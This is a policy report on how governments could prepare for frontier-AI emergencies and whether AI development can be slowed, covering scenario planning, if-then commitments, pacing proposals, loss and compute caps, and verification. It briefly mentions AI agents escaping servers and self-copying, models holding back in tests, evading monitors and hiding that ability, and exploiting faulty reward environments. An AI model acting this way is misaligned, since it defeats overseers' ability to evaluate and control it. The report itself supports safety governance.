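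Their method has three steps. They first build a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three either-or questions, which gives eight combinations of answers, and look for a scenario to fit each combination. For loss of control, the questions are whether the system is in few hands or many, whether the harm is tangible, and whether recursive self-improvement has taken place. Looking for a scenario for every combination is meant to prevent a lopsided list, such as the one US officials used in the 2000s, in which 12 of 15 national planning scenarios concerned terrorism.

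The second step is to rate the capabilities a government might use. Each capability combines an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. For each scenario, raters decide whether the capability is needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score the capability's effectiveness and side effects from one to three.

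The third step is to apply a decision rule. A cautious government might favour capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire. For a capability *c* and a set of scenarios *S*, the "no-regret" score is

$$R(c) = \frac{\left|\{s \in S : A = 1,\ E \ge 2,\ X \le 2\}\right|}{|S|}$$

where *A* is 1 if scenario *s* calls for the capability, *E* is its effectiveness and *X* is the severity of its side effects. A government that wanted only decisive measures would require *E* = 3 instead.

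Mobilising the right institutions and coordinating with other countries both ranked near the top under almost every rule. Under the decisive rule, however, mobilising institutions counted in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed models counted in 32%, the highest share. Coordination therefore helps almost everywhere but seldom ends a crisis by itself, so a government would also need people who can cut off a system.

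The team also measured the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise. The gap was 62% for loss of control, 57% for concentration of power, 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Preparation therefore matters most for loss of control and concentration of power, where existing agencies have the least experience.

It also has to be thorough. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 capabilities for which there was no substitute. If each of the 12 works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them work is

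$$p^{12}$$

If a response requires twelve independent steps to all succeed, a government that is 90% reliable at each step would usually fail, with only a 28% chance of success. That chance rises to 54% if each step is 95% reliable and 89% if each is 99% reliable.

The ratings cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, so the method is more convincing than the ranking it produced. The method also still involves some forecasting, because choosing the scenarios requires a judgement about the future. Every scenario in the library fits at least two of the five possible worlds the British government has described for 2030, but most would not happen in the one where AI progresses slowly.

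Mengesha and colleagues recommend two inexpensive measures that don't depend on the exact ranking. Governments can name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which officials already have working contacts at AI companies, their suppliers and foreign regulators. Britain, which they consider the most advanced country in AI policy, has not named anyone to work out what all its departments would need.

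### If-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer states in advance what it will do if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer will withhold the model until stronger safeguards are in place. People can agree on such a rule without agreeing on when, or whether, a model will have that ability.

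Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by the end of 2025. The policies have had some effect. In May 2025, Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, and it treated that uncertainty as a reason to strengthen the model's security.

The "if" part depends on tests, which may miss an ability, and on thresholds, which vary too much between companies for outsiders to compare easily. The "then" part depends on the company keeping its word. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and, in extreme cases, not to develop or release a model. Zhang and colleagues report that eight of them had not published a framework by December 2025.

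In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Any slowdown now depends on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. If every company waits for the others, none will stop, although stopping alone might achieve little. Voluntary thresholds can still matter, since OpenAI slowed down in August when it found that Astra might have reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. But that was after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to be careful.

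A developer's commitment also covers only what the developer will do. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to make their own commitments, stating who will act, and with what powers, when a model crosses a threshold. Governments should also be able to verify and enforce developers' commitments.

### Why coordination gets less attention

Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), argues that companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and largely neglect how everyone would work together if prevention failed. He thinks society probably spends too little on AI safety overall, and that prevention remains the best protection against the worst outcomes. But he argues that extra effort would now do the most good in coordination, because so little has gone into it.

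He considers the cause structural, since whoever prepares pays the cost while the benefits are spread across society. Suppose drills and standby staff cost a company $5 million a year and reduce the expected damage from an emergency by $100 million. If the company would suffer only 2% of that damage, preparing saves it $2 million, so it has no financial reason to spend the $5 million. Managers may also prefer vague plans, because a published trigger limits their freedom to bargain with regulators and respond to rivals.

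Uncertainty makes cooperation harder still. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avert a disaster. When they were unsure how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and would have preferred to cooperate. Nobody knows the corresponding threshold for AI.

The argument about costs can't fully explain why coordination lags behind prevention, because outsiders also receive most of the benefit when a company tests its models carefully. A simpler explanation may be that a company can test a model alone, but a joint plan is useless until others take part.

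Mengesha proposes a registry of planned responses. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would use. The authority could then discover, for example, that four companies were all counting on the same small government team. Companies with good plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public contracts, and could forfeit a bond if they failed to act as promised. The registry could begin without a treaty, in one country with a few willing participants.

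### How ready countries are

The broadest comparison of countries is the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Researchers, mostly at Chinese institutions, assessed 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to 31 August. They checked 130 facts, such as whether a country had an official channel for reporting AI incidents, and used them to place each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (highest) to D (lowest). They did not calculate overall scores or rank the countries.

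The table shows how many countries reached one of the top two tiers on the indicators most relevant to an emergency. The report describes countries in these tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Countries in the top two tiers | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | About two-thirds | An official body with this task, a risk report, and either regular reports or warnings |
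| Emergency response | About 40% | A plan or procedure that covers AI, some coordination or follow-up, and either an exercise or a real incident |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | Under 30% | A multinational exercise involving AI, and an agreement or joint warning |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty, and at least one public record of an incident |
| Control of deployment | About a fifth | Rules for stopping a system, and at least one case of stopping or restricting one since 2024 |

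More countries can monitor for danger than can respond to it, and fewer still have practised responding with their neighbours. Even the monitoring result is weaker than it looks, because a government can meet the standard by publishing regular reports about AI risks, which would not help it notice that a model had escaped from a company's servers overnight.

The emergency response standard is also low. A country that has dealt with one real incident can reach the top tier without having held an exercise. This helps explain why about ten countries qualify, although in February The Strategist found only one with a national AI crisis plan. The World Internet Conference researchers accept any emergency procedure that covers AI, and their data are six months newer.

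The assessment may also miss some preparations, because the researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence, and governments often keep emergency plans secret. The results are therefore a better guide to where countries have formal arrangements than to which country would cope.

### How preparation can go wrong

Britain's influenza plan is the standard example of preparing for the wrong emergency. Its medical assumptions failed in the Covid-19 pandemic, but its draft legislation became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Similarly, a detailed script for an escaped AI model might fail in a biological attack, but the same phone numbers, legal powers and technical staff would still help. Governments should therefore spend more on general abilities like these than on scripts, and keep the scripts short so that they are easy to abandon if they don't fit the emergency.

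Plans also go out of date. The US planning scenarios from the 2000s kept shaping the government's list of capabilities long after the threats had changed. AI agents improve so fast that an annual review would be too slow for any part of a plan that depends on what they can't do.

An untested plan may be worse than no plan if it leads people to take more risk. A company might release a model, or an official might allow the release, because there is a written plan for withdrawing it. Mengesha admits that his registry could create false confidence in this way, and that organisations might file responses they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out.

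Emergency powers can also be abused. A minister who can switch off a model within an hour could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to shut down a popular service before an election. The agencies that write the scenarios may exaggerate threats to gain new responsibilities. Preparing in advance at least gives legislators time to limit the powers, and they rarely have that time during a crisis. They can define narrow triggers, make orders expire within days, and let a court review the evidence afterwards. The limits shouldn't require approval from several bodies before the first order, because that would restore the delay the powers are meant to remove.

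### What a useful exercise would have to show

Most published exercises have tested how people deliberate. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the US president's senior security officials and recommended a response. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants wanted governments to agree beforehand on when to escalate. Participants also discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. Such discussions show which decisions are hard, but they can't test whether a data centre's night staff would recognise a valid order and know how to carry it out.

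Testing a prepared response requires a live exercise. Organisers could place a harmless agent on rented computers at several cloud companies in at least two countries, then let it copy itself within agreed limits. The exercise should begin without warning and with the kind of evidence a real responder would see first, such as an unexplained bill or strange network traffic. Participants should have to find the agent, trace it to its developer, obtain a genuine legal order and shut down every copy.

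The organisers should record how long each stage takes and compare the total with a realistic warning time. OpenAI had two weeks between its first alarm and the break-in at Hugging Face, but Hugging Face had no warning. A team that needs five days would have been in time at OpenAI but much too late at Hugging Face. The organisers should also include at least one false alarm, because responders also need to be able to stand down when there is no emergency.

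International exercises of this kind are possible. In April 2026, the World Health Organization ran one, Polaris II, which tested how countries would share information and move staff during a major disease outbreak. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends regular AI exercises that include companies and non-profit organisations and, separately, a procedure for reviewing incidents and learning from them.

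A few successful exercises would prove little, because a response system that fails one time in four would still pass even ten independent exercises in a row about 6% of the time. Exercises are much better at finding faults, so the organisers should publish the time taken at each stage, name the step that failed and say who will fix it. They should test that step again within months, in a different scenario, because participants who recognise the original one will be faster without being better prepared.

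## Can development be slowed to gain time?

Preparation helps institutions respond faster. The other remedy is to slow AI development so that dangerous abilities arrive later. In the autumn of 2026, senior people at two leading developers proposed speed limits, which would cap how fast or how far frontier capabilities may grow before safety measures catch up.

### Amodei's two essays

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because models could barely act on their own, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

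Amodei changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks more capable agents with a similar disposition could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

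He proposed that each company give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, as some bank supervisors work inside the banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements:

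- **Risk assessments** whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use one internally.
- **Compulsory testing** by government agencies or by organisations they license.
- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier company.
- **A waiting period** before a much more capable model may help to improve later models.
- **Pacing**, for which he favours blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

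The waiting period is the speed limit in the narrow sense. Amodei wants it to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, with no human intervention or understanding. He suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it. If every generation of models has to wait *w* days before it can work on the next, there can be at most

$$\frac{365}{w}$$

generations a year, or four to six under his proposal. The rule would add little to a cycle that already takes many months. It would matter far more if AI could otherwise build its successor in a week. But a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last.

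Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, which would still allow 26 generations a year. The wait could grow over time (*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, The Straits Times, 2026). The company has also delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz, 2026). It is moving more than 100 staff to safety work, and Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin, 2026).

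Fourteen days is too short for much outside scrutiny, whereas METR's eleven-week assessment would fit into a 90-day wait.

### Common limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a different proposal on 22 November. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. Once that milestone was reached, developers would agree on the next limit.

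He did not say where the first limit should be. He wants developers to agree on how to evaluate a model with a loss of 0.70 or less, and how to challenge the arguments for its safety, before anyone uses it. He expects further transformative abilities at that level.

Loss has a practical advantage over most other measures because developers can usually forecast it from small training runs before they pay for a large one. A limit on loss could therefore stop a model before it is trained.

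Comparing companies is harder. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a text equally well, but one company uses 1.3 times as many tokens for it. If the other company's model has a loss of 0.76, this one's is

$$\frac{0.76}{1.3} \approx 0.58$$

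and it would break a limit of 0.68 without being any more capable. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this, and OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment wasn't hard.

The companies also measure loss on different data, so a fair limit would need a shared test text. Someone would have to keep that text secret, because a model trained on it would predict it too well.

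### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and explaining why loss alone is a poor basis for a limit.

His first objection is that loss does not reflect the gains from reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

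| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

He also argues, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), that companies could game the measure at almost no cost by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could easily do this deliberately, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game.

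Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining, though meant to improve safety, would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. If a training environment scores a model's attempts wrongly, training rewards the model for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

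These are strong objections to a limit on loss alone, but Pachocki had already asked for other measurements, so the two scientists disagree less about the principle than it appears from the headlines.

### Several measures instead of one

Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Embedded evaluators would check the figures, including those for models that outsiders can't use.

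Each of these measures has a weakness. A company learns a finished model's score only after training it, and the model may have held back in the test. A model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability. METR's estimate of research acceleration at Anthropic was too uncertain for anyone to enforce a legal limit of twofold acceleration.

The measures are more useful together if crossing the limit on any one of them is enough to stop a company. GPT-4o and o3, for example, look the same on loss but very different on the capability score. A company that hid a model's strength on one measure would still have to hide it on the others. This rule would also cause more false alarms, since any of the four measures could stop a safe model.

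None of this settles when a company may resume development. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, a strict milestone would turn a speed limit into an indefinite stop. Companies waiting at the limit would have a strong reason to argue for an easier milestone.

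### Who would check

A waiting period is hard to verify because an evaluator would have to establish that nobody had used the new model for research on any of the company's computers during that time.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every way of slowing AI development, short of switching off the chips, depends on companies regularly disclosing what they use their computing power for and independent auditors verifying it. Otherwise, a company could follow the rules on monitored computers and break them on others.

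In September Anthropic took a first step by publishing a snapshot of how it allocates its computing power, alongside measures of how much of its research AI does and how well people oversee its agents. It said that embedded evaluators would monitor such figures. But Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of this allocation midway through the assessment. The main weakness of evaluators who work at a company's invitation is that they lack a bank supervisor's legal power to demand documents. If the company refuses a request, they can only say so in their final report.

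### Limits on research computing

If auditors have to track computing power anyway, a government could limit it directly. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes to improving capabilities. In the paper's example, an unrestricted company uses 64% this way. Under a cap, it would move most of that to serving customers and some to safety research and safeguards, so its chips would keep earning money.

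Dean and Larsen (2026) describe the auditing process on the proposal's website. The company logs every job on its computers, including the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible, the model and the data, and an auditor sorts the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. They admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat this basic version, but estimate that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

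That is still a lot under a tight cap. If the error is six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap could really use 21%. The formula from Redwood Research, in which research computing has a weight of 0.45, shows what this would do. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% leaves algorithmic progress at

$$\left(\frac{15}{64}\right)^{0.45} \approx 0.52$$

of the speed it would otherwise have. At 21% the figure is 0.61. Cheating on that scale would weaken the cap without making it useless. The true slowdown might be larger, because the AI agents that now do much of the research need computing power too.

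The cap would limit research less as companies bought more chips. If a company's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, then after about 19 months it would have as much for research as it has today. At fourfold growth, the rate at which Anthropic's spending on computing has been rising, this would take just over a year. For a lasting effect, a government would have to keep lowering the cap.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as capabilities work. Making a model follow instructions better, for example, improves both its safety and its usefulness. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignoring anything that needs little computing power. They note that the easiest definition to enforce would count everything a company does, but that this would leave the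 company no room for safety research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that capping the compute used for AI research works about as well as requiring a waiting period before new models can be used, or slightly better, and that combining the two would be ideal. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later, when new generations of models would otherwise arrive in quick succession. The post says the two options are close enough that governments should choose whichever is easier to pass. A cap seems easier to check, since an auditor can compare logged hours with the number of chips a company owns, whereas a brief, forbidden use of a new model might leave little trace.

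### Would rivals follow?

Company leaders have praised one another's proposals. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In the summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing development.

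Praise doesn't commit any company to act, though, and a company that waits alone loses ground. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft in Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. The public might not object to such limits. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly.

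American law can't bind Chinese companies, which may simply catch up. If they are *L* months behind, and the two countries advance at *v*<sub>C</sub> and *v*<sub>US</sub> times today's pace, they draw level after

$$t = \frac{L}{v_C - v_{US}}$$

months. Rosen and Covino put China seven to eight months behind. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese ones did not, China would catch up in about 15 months. By then, the slowdown would have delayed American development by only seven or eight months, the length of the original lead.

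China might slow down too, even without an agreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If this cut China's pace by a quarter, the American lead would last about 30 months. Amodei also wants to restrict chip exports to keep the lead. But Stein-Perlman warns that if a slowdown restricted only models, American companies would keep accumulating better methods. One successful theft could then give China all of those methods and probably end the slowdown.

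A longer delay needs Chinese cooperation. In September, the White House set up a hotline with China on which each country can report its own AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed. The hotline can't show that either country has slowed down. To verify that, each country's inspectors would need to see how the other's data centres use their chips, and neither government has agreed to this.

### Can the companies be relied on?

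Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom. But even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Karpf doesn't think a company in Anthropic's position should be trusted to restrain itself. When Karpf wrote, Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and saw a potential market of $30 trillion.

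Anthropic's shares, which were trading publicly by the end of November, rose about 8% in early trading after the second essay appeared, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors evidently didn't think the 14-day wait and the six-week delay would cost the company much. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and the price may have moved for other reasons, but investors would probably have reacted worse to a delay that really threatened Anthropic's lead.

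However, self-interest does not fully explain the proposals. A limit on all companies would stop the leader first and let others catch up. OpenAI gave its competitors useful information when it published its loss figures. Amodei also says that obeying a new law should not protect companies from lawsuits and that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, which a company that only wanted a convenient law would be unlikely to request.

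Other critics take Amodei at his word and think he asks for too little. The mathematician Häggström had compared his first essay to a proposal to slow a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits of 14 days would add up to 84 days at most.

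Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy behind the promise. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will get others to match its standard, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's standard is far too low to justify that acceleration.

Slowing down could also do harm. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try it soon, but says nobody has worked out what it would involve. If officials have no good mechanism when they become frightened, they will adopt a bad one. Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die because of a year's delay, and the reduction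 in risk would have to outweigh those deaths.

### How much time slowing would buy

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Lifland estimates the effect of Amodei's proposals. The table combines his median figures with Larsen and Dean's estimate for a cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model starts six weeks late | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
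| 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated, 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months, respectively |
| 15% cap on research computing from January 2027 | 1 year until an "intelligence explosion" |

Starting pretraining six weeks late delays the company by only a few days, because research continues in the meantime and the improved methods make up most of the lost time. Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates the resulting delay. The estimate for the 60–90-day wait, by contrast, generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement.

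All these figures come from the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to speed up its own development dramatically and wants a much longer slowdown. If AI contributes less to research than the group believes, keeping a new model out of research for three months would delay progress by less than it estimates. The ranking of the measures is probably more reliable than the estimated number of weeks.

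A more general estimate doesn't depend on a theory of self-improvement, only on the fact that halving the rate of growth doubles the time to reach any given level. The table applies this to METR's 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons, on the assumption that models become dangerous once their horizon reaches some multiple of today's.

| Dangerous horizon | At the present rate | At half the rate | Time gained |
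|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 3.6 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 7.2 months | 14.4 months | 7.2 months |
| 16 times | 14.4 months | 28.8 months | 14.4 months |
| 64 times | 21.6 months | 43.2 months | 21.6 months |

New York's RAISE Act took 22 months from introduction to taking effect. If the dangerous horizon is 16 times today's, a law that took as long, introduced now, would be more than seven months late at the present rate of progress and almost seven months early at half that rate. If the dangerous horizon is four times today's, that law would be late at either rate, but one that took 12 months, as California's SB 53 did, would arrive in time at half the present rate. Slowing down therefore gains the most time when it starts early, while the danger still looks distant and the case for acting is weakest.

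Slowing development gains very little time once an emergency has begun, because an escaped agent works just as fast when AI progress is slow. A slowdown also wouldn't stop existing abilities from spreading and getting cheaper. It helps with an emergency only if somebody uses the extra months to draft emergency orders, train auditors and rehearse shutdowns.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate an international slowdown. They disagree about how hard the technical problem is, and nobody can yet settle that question.

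Governments can at least decide how to use their share of the time. Pachocki's milestones concern how well people understand and monitor AI, and companies would do most of that work. An agreement could add milestones for institutions. For instance, before companies cross the next limit, a regulator might have to show in an unannounced exercise that it can find and shut down a runaway agent within two days. If the regulator failed, companies would have to wait, which would give them a reason to help it improve. The regulator would also need a deadline, or it could hold up development by never being ready.
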